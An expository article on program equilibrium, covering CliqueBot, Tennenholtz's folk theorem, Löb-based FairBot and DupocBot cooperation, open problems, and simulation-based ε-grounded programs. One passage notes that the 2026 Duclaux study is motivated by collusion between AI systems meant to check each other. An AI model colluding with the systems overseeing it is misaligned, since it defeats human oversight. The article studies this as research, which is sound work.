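# Program equilibrium, conditional commitment and safe Pareto improvements since 2020

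## Games, commitments and programs that read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which players have computer programs choose their moves, and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. A program can make its cooperation depend on the others' code, which allows agreements that ordinary players cannot reach. Conditional commitment is the broader notion of a binding promise whose content depends on what others do or what they have committed to. Binding promises also carry a danger, because two parties can commit to incompatible demands. Research since 2020 has looked for ways to reduce this danger, mainly through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents play or bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, however they would have played originally.

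Most of this work is mathematics about very small games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, are enough to explain the main ideas.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the usual story, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are imprisoned but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice) and confessing as defecting. Game theorists replace these outcomes with numerical payoffs, where higher is better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses what it calls the traditional set, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and every Prisoner's Dilemma from here on has these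 payoffs. In payoff tables, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, which makes cooperation a dominated action. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

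Both players, however, would prefer 3 to 1. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the four in the table, and it is the outcome the players reach by this reasoning. Better information would not help, because the players already know everything about the game. Talking would not help either, because Row still does better by defecting, whatever Column says.

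Chicken is difficult for a different reason. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. These are the payoffs that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, gave it:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates, because each driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. That gives two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises, one favouring Row and one favouring Column. Both are efficient, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one half. This treats the players alike, but they crash a quarter of the time and average 0.75 each, less than the 1 they would each get if both swerved.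 Talking may not settle the matter, since a driver who hears "I am going straight" has an incentive to pretend not to have heard.

### Why the promise has to be conditional

A commitment device compels its owner to keep a promise, either by penalizing a breach or by removing the alternatives, as when an invading army burns its boats. In Chicken, an unconditional commitment works well for the driver who makes it. If Row visibly fixes the steering wheel, Column's best reply is to swerve, and Row gets a payoff of 1.5. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. The literature on commitment races studies this problem.

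In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment doesn't help the player who makes it. If Row binds herself to cooperate no matter what, Column can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 0. If Row binds herself to defect, she gets 1, which she would have had anyway. But suppose she binds herself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column must then choose between mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1, and cooperates out of self-interest. Dafoe and colleagues point out that only one player needs to be able to make such a commitment.

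Taking turns does not produce cooperation unless something binds Column's response in advance. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees the move. Even if Row cooperates, Column prefers 5 to 3 and defects. Row foresees this and defects too.

When both players make the conditional promise, their rules may not determine what happens. If each adopts the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If Row's rule is to match Column and Column's is to do the opposite of Row, no pair of moves satisfies both. Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided this circularity with a hierarchy of games. The lowest level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. One level up, Column may choose a rule for responding to Row's move, and at the next level Row may choose a rule for responding to Column's rule. Mutual cooperation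 becomes an equilibrium at that level, with Column imitating Row's move and Row cooperating only if Column's rule is to imitate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two good doubts about this solution. The first is that nobody has explained how the players decide which level they are on or who takes which role. The second is that if a conditional strategy is only an intention, a player has no clear reason to expect the other to carry it out when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff. Programs deal with the second doubt, because a program runs as written. They also replace the circular reasoning with a question about code, which has a definite answer for any two programs that halt.

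### The program game

Start with an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and call it the base game. In the program game built on it, also known as an open-source game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and outputs an action in the base game, and the players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. In the notation of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, slightly simplified, run(p, q) is the action that program p outputs when it reads program q. A player who submits p against q then receives

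U(p, q) = u(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

where u is that player's payoff in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own.

The definition requires every program to stop and produce an action. Tennenholtz (2004), whose paper *Program Equilibrium* named the concept, ensured this by using a programming language without loops. Earlier writers had imposed a time limit, or had given each player a default action in case the program never finished.

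The setting also assumes complete transparency, meaning that each agent can learn everything about the other's program or policy before acting. This is a strong assumption for people but less strange for software. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists several possible interpretations of the setting: people designing AI agents that will meet, the agents themselves, smart contracts, institutions with published rules, and language models whose "programs" are the prompts their users write.

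### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

Suppose Column submits CliqueBot. If Row submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and Row gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's program finds a difference and defects. Row then gets 1 if Row's program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and an average between 0 and 1 if it randomises. All of these are less than 3, so Row can't gain by deviating. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium in which both programs cooperate, even though the players play the game only once.

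Defection still dominates in the original game, where Column's action stays fixed when Row changes hers. In the program game, changing Row's program can change what Column's program does, so "always defect" no longer dominates the alternatives.

A program cannot check for a copy of itself by storing its full text and comparing, because the stored text would have to contain itself. In Tennenholtz's version, the computer that runs both programs has both files and compares them. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988; no connection to Nigel Howard's hierarchy) had already shown that a program can make the comparison itself. The program contains its instructions twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks as data. It checks that the input begins with the quoted text and that the rest of the input is that same text in quotation marks. The paper includes a working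 example in 37 lines of BASIC.

Howard called the strategy MIRROR and imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors each meet every other program once. With the payoffs used here, each MIRROR earns 3 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. Each defector earns 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A small group of defectors invading a population of MIRRORs would do badly.

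Cooperation does not depend on the players being the same individual in any interesting sense. Howard answered the objection that two identical programs are really one player, so that no Prisoner's Dilemma takes place, by pointing out that the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for this game and differ in everything else. One can even write two different programs that each recognise the other but not themselves.

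### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

CliqueBot is a special case of a much more general result. Tennenholtz asked which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce in an arbitrary game, and the answer is nearly all the payoffs one could ask for. Stating this precisely requires two definitions.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, given that the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response is to defect too. In Chicken it is 0.5, because the worst Column can do is go straight, and Row's best response is to swerve. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff. They are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, where players may randomise, but only independently of each other.

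By the theorem, the payoffs achievable in program equilibrium are then exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. It is called a folk theorem after older results about repeated games, where players can sustain almost any reasonable arrangement by threatening to punish a cheat in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but programs can still punish a deviation because they detect it by reading each other's code before anyone has moved.

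In this construction, the players agree on a target, which specifies a strategy for each of them. They all submit the same program text, which contains the target and, for every player i and every other player j, the punishment strategy j must use to help hold i to the minimax payoff. When the program runs for player j, it compares each other player's program with its own, in order. At the first mismatch, it plays j's part of the punishment for that player and stops. If all the programs match, it plays j's part of the target. A lone deviator therefore gets at most the minimax payoff. The target gives every player at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone.

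Conversely, at least in two-player games, no equilibrium gives a player less than their minimax payoff, because that player could instead submit a program that ignores its input and plays the strategy that guarantees that payoff.

Tennenholtz supplied the name "program equilibrium", the general theorem for any number of players, and a proof with an explicit programming language, but parts of the idea are older. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Howard took the idea of players who can recognise each other's type from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Shortly before publication, Howard also found that R. P. McAfee had reached the self-recognition result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in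 an unpublished 1984 paper. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, had extended the argument beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to any outcome of a two-player game that each player can enforce by threatening a fixed punishment, but left the proof as an exercise.

### What the theorem left open

The equilibrium is extremely brittle. Howard noted in 1988 that adding a few spaces to one line of the self-recognising program, and adjusting the stored copy to match, produces a second program that recognises itself just as well. The two programs defect against each other although they differ only in spacing. Cooper and colleagues make the same complaint about slightly different CliqueBots written in separate communities. Two programmers who have never spoken will almost certainly write different texts, and players who can agree on an exact text in advance have already solved a large part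 of their cooperation problem.

The natural fix is for a program to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. The simplest way is to run the other program. But if the other program does the same, each waits for the other's answer and neither finishes, a regress that Howard also described. Around 2000, Nakayama tried an intermediate approach, generalising Howard's program to one that recognises a whole class of similar programs. Most later work has instead used programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or programs that simulate the opponent in a way that is sure to end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation.

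The theorem also allows far too many equilibria, and robustness would not fix that. For example, two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise survives in the program game, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input.

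An equilibrium can also be lopsided. Suppose the target is for Row to always cooperate and Column to cooperate only half the time, so that Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. Both figures exceed the minimax payoff of 1, so Tennenholtz's construction makes this an equilibrium as stable as the fair one. Row would prefer the fair outcome's 3, but once Column has submitted the lopsided program, Row can get at most 1 by deviating.

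In Chicken the two difficulties together can lead to a crash. Each program punishes a mismatch by going straight, since that holds the other driver down to 0.5. Suppose Row's program targets the outcome in which Column swerves, while Column's targets the one in which Row swerves. The programs' texts differ, so both carry out the punishment and the drivers crash. They would also crash if both programs targeted the outcome in which both drivers swerve, but one contained a stray space. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a mismatch loses the players only the gains from cooperation, since they still get the 1 they would have had without programs. In Chicken it leaves them with 0, less than either could have guaranteed by swerving. The theorem does not cover this case, because it considers one player deviating from an arrangement that everybody else has already adopted, not how they came to adopt the same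 one.

### The 2020 agenda

In December 2020 Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "Cooperative AI" as a research field. They organised it around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They included commitment because even fully informed parties can fail to cooperate if they can't make credible promises or threats.

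Dafoe and colleagues classified commitment devices in two ways. A device is unilateral if one agent can use it alone and multilateral if several agents must consent before it takes effect. It is unconditional if it fixes an action and conditional if the action depends on events or on what others do. Unilateral unconditional devices are probably the easiest to obtain, because it is often enough to take a step that is hard to reverse, as when a large firm commits to a technical standard. Unilateral conditional devices are more powerful but typically much harder to build. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, with legal contracts as the standard case.

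Unilateral commitments can together amount to a joint one if each is conditional on the others. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states promise the same. CliqueBot has the same structure, since its author writes it without anyone's consent, but whether it cooperates depends on what the other player has committed to.

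Dafoe and colleagues asked AI researchers to develop languages for writing down commitments, with a precise account of what each one requires. They also wanted algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to, better predictions of how agents respond when others commit, and studies of particular domains, such as disarmament, where some available commitment would leave people better off. They named reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and trusted hardware as commitment devices. They warned that cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. CliqueBot is an example, since "I defect unless you are my copy" is a threat as much as an offer.

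Three groups did much of the work that followed. At Berkeley, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell developed the proof-based programs. At Carnegie Mellon, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked on simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic conflict involving AI systems, has concentrated on commitments and bargaining. The groups overlap. Oesterheld's 2018 paper, for example, appears on the Center's website. The Center's programme is still running. Anthony DiGiovanni posted a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements for it in April 2026, which is listed on LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory* page.

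## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

CliqueBot compares texts, so a stray space makes it defect. A sturdier program would examine the other's code to determine whether the other will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) described such a program, called FairBot. It cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to follow from Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because one can encode any program's text as a number.

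CooperateBot ignores its input and always cooperates. This has a short proof, so FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot always defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. For the same reason, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, which seems circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955.

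### Löb's theorem and the apparent circle

Write ⊢ φ for the fact that PA proves the sentence φ. Write □φ for a sentence of arithmetic, one that PA can itself reason about, which states that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves the conditional "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", PA also proves φ. This is odd because anyone who trusts PA believes the conditional for every φ, yet PA cannot prove it for every φ. For example, if φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA could prove only if it also proved 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

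Now take two FairBots, possibly written differently. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation in five steps:

1. ⊢ □B → A, and ⊢ □A → B. This follows from reading the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two halves of step 1.
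3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both cooperate yields a proof that each does.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 3 and 2.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both cooperate because of it. Neither has to wait for the other's output, since the proof doesn't require running either program. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects by default and only a proof that the other program will cooperate changes what it does.

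The derivation may still feel like a trick until one sees why Löb's theorem holds. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → φ. Roughly, Ψ is "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". The argument then runs:

1. Given a proof of Ψ, one can construct a proof of φ. Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → φ, and checking the proof of Ψ establishes □Ψ. PA can follow this reasoning, so ⊢ □Ψ → □φ.
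2. Since PA proves □φ → φ by assumption, ⊢ □Ψ → φ.
3. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has just proved Ψ.
4. PA can check that proof, which gives □Ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

The self-reference in Ψ replaces the endless chain in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something.

A newer argument avoids Ψ. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a blog post, uses James Payor's lemma that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", because such a group cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. By the lemma, if a group will cooperate once it has verified its own trustworthiness, then it cooperates. The proof takes six short lines, and the first post estimates that the approach reduces the length or complexity of the proofs by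 roughly a factor of three. The programs differ slightly from FairBots because they search for a proof of trustworthiness rather than of cooperation itself.

### FairBot's reach, and PrudentBot

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because the argument uses only what the programs do. They can also use different logics, as long as both logics contain a common core strong enough for the Löb argument. For example, Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second program relies on a false axiom, so it loses the guarantee against exploitation.

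Barasz and colleagues saw a fault in FairBot, which is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could safely defect and get 5. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. They defend exploiting such a trusting program by arguing that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot but are not owed cooperation. Their example is a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, which nobody repays by infecting friends.

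FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore runs its extra check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The same problem is worse when proofs have a maximum length.

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler agents. An algorithm can calculate what any two modal agents do against each other, and two of the authors wrote a program that does this. No modal agent is best against all others. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with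 DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues say these results do not yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that the results assume perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that the computations may be intractably long.

### When proofs have a maximum length

FairBot as defined is impossible to run in practice, because its search through infinitely many candidate proofs never ends if no proof exists. The bounded version, DupocBot(k) (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every string of up to k characters. It cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

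Such a program's behavior can depend on k. Two copies of DupocBot defect when k is 10, because ten characters are too few even to state that the other cooperates, but they cooperate when k is large. Critch (2016) proved this using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Here □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and p[k] is a statement that mentions k. By the theorem, if PA, or a suitable extension of it, proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] holds for all large k, then p[k] has a proof of at most k characters once k is large enough. Taking p[k] to be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" gives the result.

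Two copies of DupocBot(k) with large k also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 3. A player could get more only by defecting while the other cooperates, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

No one knows how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem for mathematicians and expects that finding a number will require a repaired form of Critch's cooperation argument. A designer could use a bound with explicit constants to decide how much searching a program should do.

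### Pairs that behave against expectation

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares DupocBot(k), which defects unless it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will cooperate, with CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent will defect. For large k, two DupocBots cooperate with each other, while two CupodBots defect. This is counterintuitive because CupodBot seems the nicer of the two. It defects only against opponents that provably defect, so it never exploits anyone.

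Löb's theorem also explains why two CupodBots defect against each other, with cooperation and defection swapped. If a short proof existed that they defect, they would find it and defect, so by the bounded version of the theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues put the DupocBot question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in several talks. After five minutes' discussion, about 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect. Most pictured a regress too long for any finite proof.

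Two more programs look for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof that two CIMCICs both cooperate would also prove both of their conditionals, so the prediction that they cooperate is self-fulfilling too. The table shows what was known in 2022, with the same large k for both programs.

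| Pair | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | both cooperate |
| DupocBot and CIMCIC | both cooperate |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | both defect |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | both defect |
| CupodBot and DIMCID | both defect |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | open (problem 3) |
| CupodBot and CIMCIC | open (problem 5) |
| DupocBot and DIMCID | open (problem 6) |

The other seven of Critch and colleagues' ten open problems are more varied. Problem 1 is to prove Löb's theorem using direct self-reference, without the sentence Ψ. Problem 7 is to develop a general logic of provability that keeps track of proof lengths, and problem 8 is to find an algorithm that uses this logic to report how long each program must search. Problem 4 is the practical question of whether two DupocBots with a cleverer search can run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation.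 Problem 9 is whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Problem 10 adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The task is to find a program that aims for mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail. DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify, and problem 2 is to determine when its presence would lead a whole population to do the same.

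They also apply the results to companies and governments that can inspect each other's rules. If an institution cooperates until it is sure the other will defect, greater openness may lead to defection. They advise institutions that expect to become transparent to first adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating once they know the other will. The application is an analogy rather than a theorem, but it doesn't require anyone to write formal proofs.

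### A definite proof system

The 2022 results assumed an unspecified extension of PA with certain efficiency properties. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues specified one. They were interested in collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where mutual cooperation is the bad outcome. Their system, S, adds to PA two constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

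That odd axiom settles what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had already considered arguing that the two programs should take opposite actions because they are mirror images, and that DupocBot must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it. They saw a gap in this argument, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, and a fact about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching fact about defection.

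S is designed to treat the two actions symmetrically. Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof gives a valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA don't mention the constants and the new axiom remains an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues also had to construct names for programs that change correctly under the exchange, since a program's ordinary code number would stay the same. DupocBot's search for a sentence therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's search for the mirrored sentence does, so DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot if and only if CupodBot defects against DupocBot. DupocBot's design rules out being exploited in this way, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0. This holds for every k; Critch and colleagues had conjectured it for large k. The proof covers only S, and a system that wrote 0 for one action and 1 for the other would need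 a further argument.

DIMCID defects against every opponent when k is large. A proof that it defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. A proof of defection would therefore lead to defection, and by Löb's theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect. This refutes an example in the 2022 paper, in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, and answers problem 6 by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect.

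Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted core verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but a reader has to trust only Lean, a library of mathematical logic and ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can check its own proofs with a bounded amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to a proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem. The result that two DupocBots cooperate in S therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about efficiency.

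### What depends on an open question

Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. The formalisation decides 69 of them, and the other nine depend on an open question about proof length.

The problem arises when DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and that proof has to show that a search of size k fails.

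For any fixed k, S can prove that a failed search finds nothing, because there are finitely many candidate proofs to check. But the proof may be much longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-referring program to show that, for some failed searches of size k, S has no proof of size k that they fail. Whether S has one in this case is related to its consistency. If DupocBot found its proof, S could prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that ruling out contradictions in proofs of up to n symbols takes at least nᵋ symbols, for some constant ε > 0, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. So it isn't known whether both programs cooperate or DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. The doubt would disappear if DupocBot searched much further than this opponent, but it remains when both search equally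 far.

Problem 5 depends on the same open question. CupodBot and CIMCIC may both cooperate, both defect, or CIMCIC may exploit CupodBot, depending on which proofs fit within the programs' search limits. For problem 9, a bounded PrudentBot exists and defects against CooperateBot as intended, but whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot also depends on the open question. The 2014 PrudentBot used a stronger logic for its extra check. A bounded program can only search for longer proofs, and here its opponent searches just as far.

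### The cost of searching, and neural networks

Proof-based cooperation therefore tolerates differences in wording, but not every difference in how a program reaches its decision. For example, CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot may not cooperate in return. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, at least when the other program's code is tangled, because DupocBot gives other designers a reason to write programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. That argument is reasonable when designers can choose how to write their programs, but the incentive helps less when a program is produced by training.

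A more immediate obstacle is that the time needed to check every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k. Oesterheld raised this as a possible reason to prefer simulation. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, and that two DupocBots halt almost at once if they start with the proof that they both cooperate. The reply is right, but a ready-made proof must fit the details of both programs, so this approach requires some of the advance agreement that CliqueBot needed. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and freedom in how one writes the program. A proof that fails the check does less harm than a difference in text does to CliqueBot, because the program can discard that proof and keep searching.

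Large neural networks are the hardest case. The proofs above are short because the programs' rules are short. DupocBot's code makes clear what it will do if it finds a proof, but nobody can tell what a network will do on a given input by reading its billions of learned weights. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, running the network is itself a kind of proof, but it is a very long one, and if the network's decision depends on predicting the other program, the problem of circular prediction returns. They concede that much work remains to connect their "toy programs" with large language models. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, will identify features that other agents can reason about.

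Critch and colleagues are more optimistic about reasoners that don't use formal logic. They argue that the theorem needs only agents that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations, and keep track of the resources they require. General intelligence would include these abilities. But a neural network's beliefs are often wrong or held with partial confidence, and the theorem depends on proofs that are never wrong. Their probabilistic DupocBot addresses only part of this problem. It cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, so two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time. Although its action is random, it still relies on a proof that must be correct.

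Levine points to logical induction as a way to handle uncertainty about the reasoning itself. This method assigns something like market prices to unproved sentences and revises them as proofs come in. A program could use it to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate, but Levine gives no theorem showing that such programs would cooperate. The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* expresses the hope that the lemma may extend to probabilities in a way that Löb's theorem does not.

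Even if proof search were reliable and took little compute, the players would still have to settle which outcome to agree on. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, Chicken has several efficient outcomes that favour different drivers. Barasz and colleagues note that in games like Chicken, the natural counterparts of FairBot only turn the original game into another coordination or bargaining problem.

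## Programs that cooperate after simulating each other

A program can run its opponent's program even if it can't prove anything about it, just as it can run a neural network without understanding the weights. The obvious rule is to run the opponent's program with one's own program as input, then copy the result. This works if only one player adopts it, because if Row's program copies, Column does best to submit a program that cooperates. If both players adopt it, each program has to simulate the other before it can act, which leads to the infinite regress that Howard described.

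### A coin that ends the regress

Oesterheld fixed this with a biased coin. The resulting program, known as the ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps, where ε is a small fixed probability:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this one and copy its action.

When two copies of the program meet, each run in the chain of simulations has probability ε of being the last. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate with probability 1. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

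The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Depending on the coin flip, the program either cooperates outright, as tit for tat does in the first round, or copies the opponent's move from the simulation rather than from a previous round.

How small does ε have to be? Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded program and Row submits one that always defects. Column's program cooperates with probability ε, so Row averages

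5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε is above 1/2. But Row has a better deviation. Let Row's program defect with probability q and otherwise cooperate. Column's program simulates it with fresh random numbers, so it defects with probability d = (1 − ε)q, independently of what Row's program does in the real game. Row then averages

3(1 − q)(1 − d) + 0(1 − q)d + 5q(1 − d) + 1qd = 3 + 2q − 3d − qd.

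Substituting for d gives

3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither subtracted term can be negative, so Row can't gain. If ε is above 1/3, Row can average more than 3 by defecting with a small enough probability q. With ε = 0.4 and q = 1/6, for example, Row averages about 3.02, while constant defection would bring only 2.6. When defection is rare, the other program is usually cooperating when Row defects, so Row earns an extra 2. Row's program is usually cooperating when the other program retaliates, so Row loses 3. Row therefore gains if fewer than two thirds of its defections lead to retaliation.

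Every program that halts against Column's program corresponds to some value of q, so two ε-grounded programs form a program equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 1/3, a chain averages two simulations, so the method takes little compute in this game. A smaller ε reduces the program's loss against a constant defector, where it averages 1 − ε instead of the 1 it could have guaranteed.

### What the program cooperates with

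The ε-grounded program responds only to what its opponent does, so the spacing and wording of the opponent's code don't matter. It and some proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. Interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld argued this for CIMCIC, a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This proof is easy when the opponent is the ε-grounded program, because that program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's action. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded program.

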